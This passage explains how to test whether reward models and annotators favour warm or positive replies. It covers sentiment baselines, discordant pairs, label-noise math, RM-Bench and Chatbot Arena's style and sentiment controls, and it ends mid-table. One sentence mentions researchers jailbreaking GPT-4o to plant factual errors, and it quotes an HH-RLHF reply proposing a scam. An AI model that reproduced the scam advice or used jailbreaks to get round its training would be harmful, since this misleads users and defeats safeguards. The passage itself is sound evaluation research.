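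Long replies cause a different error, saturation. Sums of 5, 10, and 20 give scores of 0.79, 0.93, and 0.98 respectively, and two replies with sums of 20 and 30 differ by only 0.01. In the documentation for *vaderSentiment-js*, a JavaScript version of VADER, the example "VADER is very smart, handsome, and funny" scores 0.8545 with three compliments in seven words. A long, courteous reply can easily contain more positive words than that.

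A larger sum always gives a larger score, so a baseline that always picks the more positive reply makes the same guesses from saturated scores as from raw sums. Saturation matters when a researcher averages the score gaps or ignores small ones, because two long replies with very different sums can get nearly the same score.

The sum also tends to grow with length, because the longer of two equally friendly replies usually contains more positive words. Averaging the scores of individual sentences reduces this problem, but it also dilutes a warm opening line in a long technical answer, which may be what the annotator noticed.

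### Improving and checking the scores

The easiest improvement is to score only the final reply. In HH-RLHF, both texts in a pair usually repeat the same earlier turns. If those turns added 10 to both sums in the drinking pair, the scores would become 0.966 for the rejected text and 0.959 for the chosen one. The gap would shrink from 0.126 to 0.007, even though the final replies hadn't changed.

Comparing replies to the same prompt also helps, because unpleasant topic words that both replies use largely cancel out. The error comes back when one reply refuses or discusses the subject in more detail than the other.

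A researcher should also check the scores against people's ratings of tone, using replies to the same prompt because those are what the baseline compares. Scores could agree well with people's ratings across a whole dataset merely because replies about birthdays sound happier than replies about burglary, yet fail to show which of two replies about burglary is friendlier. Refusals and long replies need separate checks because word lists are most likely to fail on them.

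People's ratings aren't perfectly reliable either. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) had crowdworkers rate the same 3,207 words and phrases from −4 to 4. Workers rated 180 of these terms twice, and their two ratings differed 37% of the time. When they differed, the average difference was 1.27 points.

The researchers compared this method with best-worst scaling, in which workers see four terms and pick the most positive and the most negative. A term's score is the percentage of times workers picked it as most positive minus the percentage they picked it as most negative. To test reliability, the researchers randomly split the answers into two halves and ranked the terms using each half. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. For positive phrases that contained a negator, such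 as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

UltraFeedback suits this method well because it has four replies to every instruction. A person could read all four and pick the friendliest and the least friendly, which would settle five of the six possible comparisons. But reading four long replies takes far more effort than reading four phrases, so the gain in reliability might be smaller.

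### Ignoring gaps too small to notice

If VADER scores one reply at 0.52 and another at 0.51, a reader probably won't notice a difference in tone, so a baseline can have a dead zone, a range of small score gaps in which it makes no guess.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad estimated the smallest difference in sentiment that people can perceive between words or short phrases. For pairs of terms, they measured how often people judged the higher-scoring term to be more positive. When the scores were nearly equal, this happened about half the time, as it would by chance. They defined the least perceptible difference as the smallest score difference at which they could be 99.9% confident that agreement was above 50%. It was 0.069 on their scale from −1 to 1.

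A dead zone of 0.069 is unsuitable for VADER, even though its scores also run from −1 to 1, because the two scales measure different things. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's scores come from people's choices between short terms, while VADER's are sums of word values compressed into that range. With this dead zone, a baseline using VADER would make no guess whenever both sums were above 10, even if one reply was far more effusive than the other. VADER's usual cut-offs of −0.05 and +0.05 are also unsuitable, because they separate neutral texts from positive and negative ones and don't apply to the gap between two texts.

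Repeating the procedure with chatbot replies would be better. People would read two replies to the same prompt and say which was friendlier, and the researcher would find the score gap at which their answers began to agree with the instrument. The threshold would still be partly a matter of choice. Agreement just above 50% is a low bar, and psychologists often require 75% when they measure perceptible differences. The 99.9% criterion also depends on the amount of data, since more judgments could confirm agreement on smaller differences.

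The pairs inside the dead zone help check whether annotators are reacting to tone. If the slightly more positive reply wins clearly more than half of these pairs, tone is unlikely to be the reason, because annotators can hardly perceive the difference. The sentiment score is probably correlated with something else that affects their choices, such as the reply's length or the strength of the model that wrote it.

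### Building the baseline

With an instrument and a dead zone of width *d* on either side of zero, the sentiment-only baseline works as follows:

1. Put the two replies in random order as A and B, so that their position doesn't reveal the label.
2. Score each reply without the prompt, and subtract B's score from A's to get the sentiment gap.
3. Guess A if the gap is greater than *d*, guess B if it is less than −*d*, and otherwise abstain.
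4. Compare the guesses with the preference labels on held-out pairs, which played no part in choosing the instrument or *d*.

Two figures describe the result. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the baseline makes a guess, and accuracy is the share of those guesses that are right. Accuracy alone would be misleading, since a researcher could often raise it by widening the dead zone until only the easiest pairs remained. To compare rules with different coverage, one can replace every abstention with a coin toss:

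overall accuracy = coverage × accuracy + (1 − coverage) × 50%

Some pairs contain no sentiment to measure. In an HH-RLHF example, a user asks when Nebraska joined the union. One reply is "1867", and the other is "What year?" Neither contains a word with a VADER value, so the gap is zero and the baseline has to abstain, even though one reply is clearly better.

The held-out pairs should also have different prompts from the pairs used for tuning. Otherwise, replies to the same UltraFeedback instruction could end up on both sides of the split, and the test would be too easy.

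Researchers also need to measure how much sentiment adds beyond length. They can compare a length-only baseline, which picks the longer reply, with a baseline that uses both length and sentiment, testing both on the same held-out pairs.

### Results on four sets of labels

Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, came close to running this test, although their goal was to label new comparison pairs cheaply. They wrote simple rules to predict the preferred reply. One rule picks the reply with the higher VADER score. Others use length, reading difficulty, variety of vocabulary, how many numbers the text contains, and phrases that GPT-4 suggested. The rules abstain when two replies have the same value or fall outside cut-offs that the researchers chose after examining the data, so the abstentions don't show which differences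 are too small for people to notice.

A program called Snorkel then combined the rules, estimating how reliable each one is and how much they overlap, to give a probability that one reply is preferred. The researchers tried this on HH-RLHF, MT-Bench and two versions of UltraFeedback. The second version comes from the company Argilla, which found inconsistencies in GPT-4's overall scores and chose the preferred replies again using the average of GPT-4's more specific ratings.

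The first two columns of figures below give the sentiment rule's coverage and accuracy. The next two use a coin toss for each pair on which a rule abstained.

| Dataset | Sentiment coverage | Sentiment accuracy | Sentiment with coin tosses | Length with coin tosses | All rules combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 83.68% | 52.39% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| MT-Bench | 69.93% | 59.39% | 56.6% | 69.0% | 67.8% |
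| UltraFeedback | 65.13% | 55.13% | 53.3% | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback, rebinarised | 64.60% | 55.85% | 53.8% | 66.6% | 66.0% |

Hauptvogel and colleagues measured these accuracies on the same pairs they used to set the cut-offs, so the figures are probably slightly too high. They also tested the combined rules on other pairs, where accuracy was 53.0% for HH-RLHF, 56.6% for UltraFeedback and 64.5% for the rebinarised version, at most 1.6 points lower than in the table. The sentiment rule's accuracy would probably drop little on new pairs too, but the paper doesn't report it separately.

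In all four datasets, the rule of picking the more positive reply was right more than half the time. It gave about 12,000 predictions on HH-RLHF, for a margin of error of roughly one percentage point. It gave only about 600 on MT-Bench, for a margin of about four points. The real margin on MT-Bench is wider, because the dataset has just 80 questions and its pairs are far from independent.

Sentiment hardly predicts the labels on HH-RLHF. Using it to choose the preferred reply, with coin tosses to break ties, is only 2 points more accurate than chance, whereas a reward model can reach about 72% there, 22 points above chance. Sentiment does better on MT-Bench, but the result is less impressive when compared with the length rule, which was right on 70% of the pairs where it made a guess. Sentiment may do well there mainly because longer replies contain more positive words.

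A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose MT-Bench's voters paid no attention to sentiment, but the longer reply was also the more positive one in 73% of pairs. Longer replies win about 70% of the time, so the more positive reply would win in

0.73 × 70% + 0.27 × 30% ≈ 59%

of pairs. That is the sentiment rule's accuracy on MT-Bench, with no influence of sentiment whatsoever. The 73% is an assumption, but it isn't an implausible one. On HH-RLHF, the same overlap would give only about 51%, because longer replies hardly win more often than shorter ones there. Length therefore probably explains less of the small sentiment effect on HH-RLHF.

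We can't tell from the combined rules how much sentiment improves prediction beyond length. On MT-Bench and the rebinarised UltraFeedback, length alone with coin tosses did slightly better than all the rules together, so the weaker rules may sometimes have outvoted the length rule. Hauptvogel and colleagues didn't report a version without the sentiment rule. A direct test would compare replies of nearly equal length, or fit one model with length only and another with length and sentiment.

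The two versions of UltraFeedback also show how much a baseline's accuracy depends on the method used to turn ratings into labels. Both versions draw on the same collection of replies, but after Argilla's changes the length rule's accuracy rose from 57% to 67%, while the sentiment rule's rose by less than one percentage point. Neither rule's accuracy should therefore be read as a fixed measure of GPT-4's preference for long or cheerful replies.

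### Harsh words in preferred replies

Hauptvogel and colleagues also counted words from three lists in the preferred and rejected replies. One list contained offensive words, another harmful words, and the third mostly obscene or vulgar words, which they called "bad".

| Word list | HH-RLHF: preferred / rejected | UltraFeedback: preferred / rejected | UltraFeedback, rebinarised: preferred / rejected |
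|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 139 / 221 | 20 / 23 | 41 / 38 |
| "Bad" | 285 / 402 | 82 / 75 | 101 / 70 |
| Harmful | 616 / 779 | 235 / 200 | 317 / 238 |

In HH-RLHF, all three kinds of word were more common in rejected replies. In UltraFeedback, most of the counts are higher in preferred replies. Length is a simpler explanation for this than GPT-4 liking harsh language, because preferred replies in both versions of UltraFeedback are longer on average, and a longer text tends to contain more of every kind of word. In the rebinarised version, where the longer reply is preferred about two thirds of the time, preferred replies contain a third more harmful words than rejected ones. Counts per thousand words would show whether any difference remains after allowing for length.

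Many of the differences in UltraFeedback are also so small that they could easily be due to chance, such as 20 versus 23 or 82 versus 75. The gap between counts of 317 and 238 is less likely to be due to chance, although one reply that repeats a word many times can account for much of it.

Length can't explain the HH-RLHF counts, because the preferred replies are slightly longer but contain fewer harsh words. But those words may reflect what a reply helps with more than its tone toward the user. Detailed instructions for hurting someone would contain harsh words even if written politely, and annotators had good reason to reject such instructions.

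Rules based on these lists were more accurate than the sentiment rule on HH-RLHF, but they seldom applied. The offensive-word rule, which picks the reply with fewer offensive words, was right on 60% of the pairs it applied to. Those were only 1.31% of all pairs, or about 190, so the margin of error is around seven points. Even if 60% is exactly right, the rule would raise overall accuracy by just over 0.1 percentage points.

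### Sentiment and politeness in HH-RLHF

Oprea and Bâra also measured sentiment in HH-RLHF, without naming the instrument they used, and concluded that sentiment had "minimal discriminative power". The correlation with whether annotators chose a text was about 0.017 for its sentiment score and about −0.007 for markers of politeness. When they sorted the texts by emotion, they found slightly more joy and love in the chosen ones and slightly more anger in the rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar.

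The sentiment scores cluster near −1 and +1. VADER would produce this pattern on long texts because its scores saturate, and a classifier whose score measures its certainty could produce it too. The texts average about 950 characters, several times the length of either final reply in the drinking pair, which suggests that Oprea and Bâra scored whole conversations. Both members of a pair would then share much of their text, which would hide differences between the final replies.

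A correlation across all the texts can also understate how well sentiment predicts the chosen text within each pair. A correlation of 0.017 means that chosen texts were more positive than rejected ones by about 0.03 standard deviations. If the scores within each pair were unrelated, the more positive text would be the chosen one about 51% of the time. If they had a correlation of 0.9 because both texts share a conversation, the same difference would give about 53%. Both percentages are approximate because they assume bell-shaped distributions, but they are compatible with the 52.39% that Hauptvogel and colleagues found, and the two studies probably describe the same small effect.

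Oprea and Bâra correctly argue that features with weak average effects can still be useful in combination. When they added length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt as features in a reward model, its accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. Sentiment wasn't one of the four features, so this result doesn't show that sentiment would help. The gain is also surprisingly large, given that all four features come from text the model already received as input.

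### How a weak average can hide strong effects

An overall accuracy close to 50% can arise in very different ways. In each of the following invented examples, the more positive reply is preferred in 52.4% of pairs, as it was on HH-RLHF.

| Pattern | Type of prompt | Share of pairs | More positive reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak effect everywhere | All prompts | 100% | 52.4% |
| Opposite effects | Harmless requests | 60% | 62% |
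| | Dangerous requests | 40% | 38% |
| Strong effect in a few cases | Emotional conversations | 8% | 80% |
| | Everything else | 92% | 50% |

When the effects are opposite, the result is 0.60 × 62% + 0.40 × 38% = 52.4%. HH-RLHF contains both kinds of prompt, so some such cancellation is likely, although neither study measured it.

In the last pattern, sentiment is irrelevant for most users but strongly predicts the label in emotional conversations. A developer who saw only the average might dismiss tone as minor and train a chatbot that is too cheerful with the people for whom tone matters most.

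Separate baselines for each type of prompt would distinguish these cases. In a sample the size of Hauptvogel and colleagues', 8% of the HH-RLHF guesses would be about 970 pairs, enough to measure an 80% win rate to within about three percentage points. The researcher would need to choose the prompt types before looking at the results, because with 20 arbitrary groups and the usual 5% significance threshold, one group would be expected to stand out by chance even if sentiment had no effect in any of them.

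Effects can also cancel within a single type of prompt. Suppose annotators like a friendly reply better than a flat one but find a gushing reply irritating, so the friendly reply beats each of the others 70% of the time. The more positive reply then wins 70% of the pairs that compare friendly with flat, and 30% of the pairs that compare friendly with gushing. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the baseline's accuracy is 50%. To detect this, the researcher would have to sort the replies into flat, friendly and gushing and calculate a win rate for each combination.

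## Pairs where the preferred reply is the less positive one

Each pair that the sentiment-only baseline gets wrong is a discordant pair, meaning the preferred reply is the less positive one. These pairs are a useful test for reward models and AI judges, because a system that relies on positive wording will do badly on them.

To collect the discordant pairs, a researcher takes the pairs for which the baseline made a prediction and selects those with a negative sentiment gap (preferred minus rejected). Pairs with a positive gap are concordant.

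The baseline scores 100% on the concordant pairs and 0% on the discordant ones by construction, because the researcher sorted the pairs by whether the baseline got them right. The informative result is how another system scores on each group.

The VADER baseline that Hauptvogel and colleagues tested was right on 52% of the HH-RLHF pairs it decided, so the other 48% are discordant. The discordant share is 41% for MT-Bench and 45% and 44% for the two versions of UltraFeedback. Their samples contain about 5,800 discordant pairs from HH-RLHF but only about 250 from MT-Bench, where accuracy measured on discordant pairs would have a margin of error of about six points.

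### The same idea in language inference

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues built a test like this for natural language inference in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). In that task, a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true, might be true or can't be true. The researchers trained a simple text classifier that saw only the hypothesis. On the SNLI dataset it was right 67.0% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 34.3% of the time.

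The classifier could do this because of how crowdworkers had written the hypotheses. Workers who needed a contradiction often just negated something, so words like "no" and "nobody" predicted that label. "Cat" did too, probably because many of the premises described photos of dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into Easy examples, which the classifier got right, and Hard ones, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of three systems that read both sentences, scored 86.5% on the whole set, 93.4% on the Easy part and 72.7% on the Hard part. The researchers concluded that such systems rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis.

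They also warned against deleting the Easy examples from the training data. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", most of the remaining examples with "no" aren't contradictions, and a system can learn the opposite rule. Similarly, a reward model trained only on discordant pairs could get every one right by always choosing the colder reply. Easy examples also contain things worth learning, such as that a dog is an animal, and in many concordant pairs the warm reply deserved to win.

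A Hard set can still contain shortcuts. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a model that was given the hypothesis plus a single word of the premise and correctly classified 15% of the SNLI examples that hypothesis-only models got wrong. A sentiment-only baseline isn't given the prompt, so it can't detect a pattern like "cheerful replies win when the user shares good news". Some discordant pairs may follow a pattern of that kind.

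A successful baseline shows only what a more capable system could be doing. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested full systems on edited examples that a hypothesis-only model had to fail, and the systems got most of them right. Similarly, Kirin (2026) notes in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* that a probe, a small classifier that reads preferences from a model's internal states, may still rely on length even if it beats a length rule.

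### What an average of 70% can hide

Nobody seems to have published the accuracy of a reward model or an AI judge on sentiment-discordant preference pairs, so the figures here are invented. Suppose 56% of the pairs in a dataset are concordant, and two reward models do as follows:

| | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 51% | 70% |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 70% |

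For Model A, the overall figure is 0.56 × 85% + 0.44 × 51% ≈ 70%. Model A does no better than chance when the preferred reply is the less positive one, but a developer who looked only at the last column would think the two models equally good.

The gap between the two groups says more than the discordant accuracy alone, because a model that scored 52% and 51% would simply be bad at the task. To get a feel for a gap of 34 points, imagine that Model A picks the more positive reply in a fraction *t* of pairs, without regard to anything else, and judges the content in the rest with accuracy *a*. Then

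accuracy on concordant pairs = t + (1 − t)a

accuracy on discordant pairs = (1 − t)a

and the gap is exactly *t*. Model A would be deciding 34% of pairs on tone and judging the others with an accuracy of 0.51/0.66, or 77%. No real reward model switches between two methods like this, but the calculation gives the gap a rough meaning. It also assumes that every label is right.

The closest thing to a published result covers a single pair, the HH-RLHF exchange about drinking, which is discordant when scored with VADER. Oprea and Bâra estimated how much each word in it contributed to a reward model's scores. "Glad" slightly raised the rejected reply's score (+0.09). "Stressed", which VADER counts as negative, raised the chosen reply's score by more (+0.17), as did "mindfulness" (+0.29). So for this pair, the model's scores didn't depend only on the number of pleasant words.

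### Label noise produces a gap by itself

Some labels are wrong because the annotator misread a reply or clicked the wrong button. These mistakes are unevenly distributed across concordant and discordant pairs, which is the method's main pitfall.

Suppose the better reply is the more positive one in 60 of 100 pairs, and 20% of the labels are flipped at random.

| Better reply | Label | Number of pairs | Type of pair |
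|---|---|---|---|
| More positive | Right | 48 | Concordant |
| More positive | Wrong | 12 | Discordant |
| Less positive | Right | 32 | Discordant |
| Less positive | Wrong | 8 | Concordant |

Of the 56 concordant pairs, 48 (86%) have the right label, compared with 32 of the 44 discordant pairs (73%). Flipping a label turns a concordant pair into a discordant one and vice versa. Since the better reply is usually the more positive one, more of the mistakes are among the discordant pairs.

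A perfect judge of content that ignores tone would agree with every correct label and disagree with every wrong one. It would therefore score 86% on concordant pairs and 73% on discordant pairs, a 13-point gap even though it has no tone bias.

In general, let *b* be the share of pairs in which the better reply is the more positive one, and *e* the share of labels that are flipped. The share of right labels is

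concordant pairs: b(1 − e) / [b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e]

discordant pairs: (1 − b)(1 − e) / [(1 − b)(1 − e) + be]

The two are equal if no labels are wrong, or if the better reply is equally likely to be the warmer or the colder one. Otherwise, when *b* is above one half, the wrong labels make the discordant pairs look harder.

An imperfect judge of content has a smaller gap. If it picks the better reply with probability *a*, regardless of tone, its gap is (2a − 1) times the perfect judge's. A content-only judge with 70% overall accuracy on these labels would have *a* = 83% and a gap of about 9 points. Under these assumptions, label noise can therefore produce a gap of at most 13 points, and only a larger gap is evidence that a model relies on tone.

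Model A's 34 points are well above that, but ignoring the noise overstates how much the model relies on tone and understates how well it judges content. Solving the equations for *t* and *a* again with 20% of labels flipped lowers the share of pairs decided on tone from 34% to 26% and raises accuracy on the rest from 77% to 92%.

### Estimating the noise

For real data, nobody knows *b* or *e*, but agreement between labellers gives a rough estimate of *e*. If two labellers make mistakes independently at rate *e*, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The crowdworkers and researchers behind HH-RLHF agreed about 63% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 25%. MT-Bench's voters agreed 81% of the time, excluding ties, which implies about 11%. The share of concordant pairs, *c*, then gives b = (c − e)/(1 − 2e).

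| Dataset | Concordant pairs | Better reply is more positive | Right labels, concordant | Right labels, discordant | Gap from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52% | 55% | 79% | 72% | 7 points |
| MT-Bench | 59% | 62% | 93% | 84% | 9 points |

These thresholds are uncertain because they depend on who made the labeling mistakes. If the HH-RLHF crowdworkers made all of them and the researchers made none, the error rate would be 37%, and the gap from noise would be 17 points instead of 7. A reward model with a 12-point gap on HH-RLHF would then no longer look biased.

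Reward models can also help find wrong labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders and averaged their scores. In about 25% of pairs, the average favoured the rejected reply, which the paper treats as a sign that the label might be wrong. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) also reports a non-negligible number of pairs in which a separate reward model disagreed with the label. Code pairs seemed less affected, perhaps because missing features and syntax errors are easy to spot.

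Using reward models to find mislabelled pairs is circular if the models rely on tone. Model A would disagree with 15% of the concordant labels and 49% of the discordant ones, so 72% of the pairs it flagged would be discordant. If a developer deleted all the flagged pairs, the share of concordant pairs would rise from 56% to 68%, and the cleaned dataset would link positive wording to preference more strongly than the original.

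The derivation also assumes that mistakes are random, and some seem to be. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* gives the example of an annotator who rated the same minimal greeting 10, 50 and 100. But a balanced answer to whether Kanye is a good role model received ratings of 87 and 54, and the difference could depend on whether "balanced" or "evasive" came to mind. If tone is what comes to mind, the mistakes will favour warm replies.

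Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of pairs when the better reply is the warmer one and 35% when it is the colder one. With *b* still at 60%, the overall error rate is still 20%, but now 79% of concordant labels and 81% of discordant labels are correct. The perfect judge's gap has slightly reversed, even though these annotators are much more biased towards warmth than those in the first example.

A discordant subset can therefore help find tone bias in a reward model, but it can't measure tone bias in the annotators, who by definition chose the less positive reply in every discordant pair. If an annotator chose a worse reply because it was warmer, that pair is in the concordant group, where it looks like all the others.

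### Warm wrong replies against cold right ones

To measure how often warmth misleads annotators, researchers need to know which reply is better without relying on the annotators' judgment. They therefore need a different kind of discordant pair, in which the reply *verified as correct* is the less positive one, whichever reply the annotators prefer.

The researcher could start with questions that have checkable answers, such as sums, programming tasks with tests, or facts in a reference work. Each question gets a right and a wrong reply, and each reply comes in a warm and a cold version of similar length. That allows four comparisons:

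| Right reply | Wrong reply | Tone favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Warm | The wrong reply |
| Warm | Cold | The right reply |
| Warm | Warm | Neither |
| Cold | Cold | Neither |

Annotators see the replies in random order, and nobody sees the same question twice. The cold-right comparison measures the share of annotators who choose a warm wrong reply over a cold right one. That share is hard to interpret without the mirror condition, in which the right reply is the warm one.

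For example, suppose annotators choose the wrong reply 40% of the time when it is warm and the correct reply is cold. If they still choose the wrong reply 35% of the time when the tones are swapped, tone has little effect and they mostly can't tell which reply is correct. If that rate is only 10%, they often can tell, but warmth makes them more likely to choose the wrong reply.

In the Bradley-Terry model, let *k* be the advantage a reply gets from being right and *w* the advantage it gets from being warm. The log-odds of choosing the right reply, ln(p/(1 − p)), are *k* + *w* in the mirror condition and *k* − *w* when tone favours the wrong reply. So *k* is half the sum of the two log-odds, and *w* is half their difference.

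| Right choices, warm right reply | Right choices, cold right reply | k | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.30 | 0.90 |

When the tones match, *w* cancels out, and the second group of annotators should be right about 79% of the time. If the matched comparisons give a very different figure, the effects of correctness and warmth don't simply add together. For example, annotators might check a cold reply more carefully, which the two numbers would not capture.

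For a cheaper version, the researcher picks factual questions from an existing preference dataset, verifies the replies, and keeps the pairs with one right and one wrong reply. These pairs show how often annotators chose a warm wrong reply. But the warm and cold replies will also differ in other ways, such as length, so the pairs can't show that warmth was the reason. The misconception pairs that Sharma and colleagues showed to crowdworkers had verified answers, but no mirror condition that swapped the tones.

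### RM-Bench

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built a test for reward models with this structure, *RM-Bench*, though for length and formatting instead of tone. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write most of the right and wrong replies to questions about general knowledge, maths, code and safety. For the general questions, they used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to insert factual errors into right replies, and people then checked both versions. Unit tests checked the code, and known answers were used to check the maths.

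GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per question. The right reply has the more elaborate style in the three Easy comparisons, the same style as the wrong reply in the three Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in the three Hard ones.

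In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence that mentioned superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" incorrectly replaced by "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the incorrect sentence raised its score to 4.66.

The calculation used for warmth also gives each reward model a content weight *k* and a style weight *w* here. The first three rows use Liu and colleagues' accuracies. The last two come from *Patterning in Practice*, in which Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) tried to reduce the style bias of a reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B by changing how much each training pair counted.

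| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | k | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Gemma 2 9B, original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, new weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.38 |

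Skywork had the best average accuracy of the nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it scored below chance on Hard pairs, where the right reply is the plainer one. Its scores depended slightly more on elaborate style than on correctness. SOLAR did better when the right reply was the plainer one, so a bias against elaborate replies is also possible.

The new training weights cut the Gemma model's style weight by two thirds. Its Hard accuracy rose by 14 points and its Easy accuracy fell by 14, so its average barely changed. The model was no better at telling right replies from wrong ones, and if anything slightly worse, although its Hard score alone would have looked like a large improvement.

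The two weights predict the Normal accuracies to within about four points, but they are a crude summary because they pool very different subjects. For example, Skywork got only 28.4% of Hard maths pairs right. The styles also differ in content. In the general-knowledge part, a concise reply has about 40 tokens (word pieces) and a detailed one at least 350, so the short correct reply leaves out a lot that a user might want to know.

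None of this measures the effect of warmth. But Liu and colleagues verified the answers independently, so a gap between Easy and Hard, unlike one between concordant and discordant pairs, can't come from annotators' mistakes. A version of RM-Bench with warm and cold replies would have the same advantage, and researchers could give it to people as well as to reward models.

### What to read by hand

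With ordinary preference data, a researcher should read a sample of discordant pairs before drawing conclusions from a gap. It is best to mix in some concordant pairs and hide the labels, so that the reader isn't looking for reasons why the colder reply won. Several kinds of pair deserve a separate count:

- **Refusals.** The preferred reply declines a dangerous request that the rejected one cheerfully helps with.
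- **Corrections.** The user claims something false, and the preferred reply contradicts it. A reward model that fails here may like agreement more than warmth.
- **Bad news.** A truthful answer about a poor prognosis or a lost deposit can be gentle and still score low.
- **Requested insults.** The user asked for a roast of a friend's haircut, so the harsher reply is the more helpful one.
- **Mis-scored text.** The preferred reply isn't really the colder one, and the instrument has misread it.

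Concordant pairs also contain mis-scored text. In an HH-RLHF exchange that Oprea and Bâra reproduce, a user wants pranks to play on a "nerd" at school. The preferred reply suggests telling someone gullible that they will win the lottery, then tricking them out of their wallet or phone. VADER counts the reply's "win", "wealth" and "value" as positive, although they describe a scam. The rejected reply suggests filling the victim's locker with dog poop. Many people would consider the theft worse, so the label itself may be wrong.

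Other pairs have no real difference in tone. Hauptvogel and colleagues show two replies to a question about the best book series. One admits to not being well-read and offers to ask about "what kinds of books you like". The other asks for time to think and asks whether the user has a particular story in mind. A word list will probably score them differently, but a reader would struggle to say which is warmer. Pairs like this belong in neither group, and a sample with many of them suggests that the dead zone is too narrow.

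The number of refusals among the discordant pairs can change how bad a result looks. Suppose refusals make up 30% of these pairs, and Model A gets 90% of them right because refusals are easy to recognise. If its accuracy on all discordant pairs is 51%, its accuracy on the others is only about 34%. On ordinary questions, Model A would then pick the more positive reply about two times out of three when the annotator preferred the less positive one.

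## Adjusting for tone in a statistical model of comparisons

Sorting pairs into concordant and discordant uses only the direction of the sentiment gap. A regression can also use the gap's size to estimate how much each extra step of warmth raises a reply's chance of winning. In 2025, the operators of Chatbot Arena tried this on their visitors' votes to rank chatbots as if they had all written in the same tone.

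### A tone term in the Bradley-Terry model

To the basic Bradley-Terry formula, an analyst can add a covariate, meaning a further measured quantity, for the difference in tone:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B + γ(t_A − t_B))))

Each *t* is the tone of a reply, for instance on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and γ is the value of one step on that scale. Fitting the model estimates the scores and γ together.

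Suppose two chatbots have equal scores and γ is 0.4. If one reply is neutral and the other very positive, the tone term is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the very positive reply wins 69% of the time. The chatbot with the neutral reply would need a score 0.8 higher to win half the time.

With the tone term added, the scores predict which chatbot would win if both replies had the same tone. In the earlier example, two equally good chatbots have basic scores that differ by 0.41 because voters pick the friendlier one 60% of the time. If the friendlier one is about one step warmer on average and γ is 0.4, the tone term accounts for nearly all of that gap, and the adjusted scores are almost equal. Voters would still pick the friendlier chatbot 60% of the time, so the adjusted scores predict their choices less accurately than the basic scores do.

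The fit can separate score from tone only if a chatbot's tone varies. If one chatbot always wrote at level 5 and its rivals always wrote at level 3, its wins could be due to its strength or its warmth, and no number of votes would settle which. In practice, γ is estimated from whether a chatbot wins more often when its reply is warmer than usual, allowing for the opponent. A strong chatbot that is always warm doesn't inflate γ, because its score accounts for its strength. But a chatbot may be warmest when it has a good answer and stiff when it has to refuse. That can still inflate γ, because a chatbot's score is the same for all its replies.

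The same approach works for things other than tone. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) describes a project that used it to rank chatbots, target phrases and players jointly.

### Style control

LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, first adjusted for length and formatting. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the regression: the length of the reply and its numbers of Markdown headers, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the regression uses the difference between the two replies divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS also normalised the results so that the coefficients could be compared.

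| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting. The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when length is left out of the regression, because replies with many lists also tend to be long. Any feature's coefficient, including the one for tone, also includes the effects of correlated features that the regression omits.

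The adjustment changed some chatbots' rankings substantially. xAI's Grok-2-mini dropped from 6th place to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

### Sentiment Control

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emojis to these features and called the result Sentiment Control. They had noticed that newer chatbots sounded more emotional, and they wanted to know whether this helped the chatbots on the leaderboard.

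Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and rated the chatbot's tone on a five-level scale. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and how pleasant the subject was. The researchers gave each level its own coefficient instead of assuming that every step up the scale has the same effect. They also refitted the regression without the length and formatting variables.

| Feature | Rubric, in brief | Coefficient | Without length and formatting |
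|---|---|---|---|
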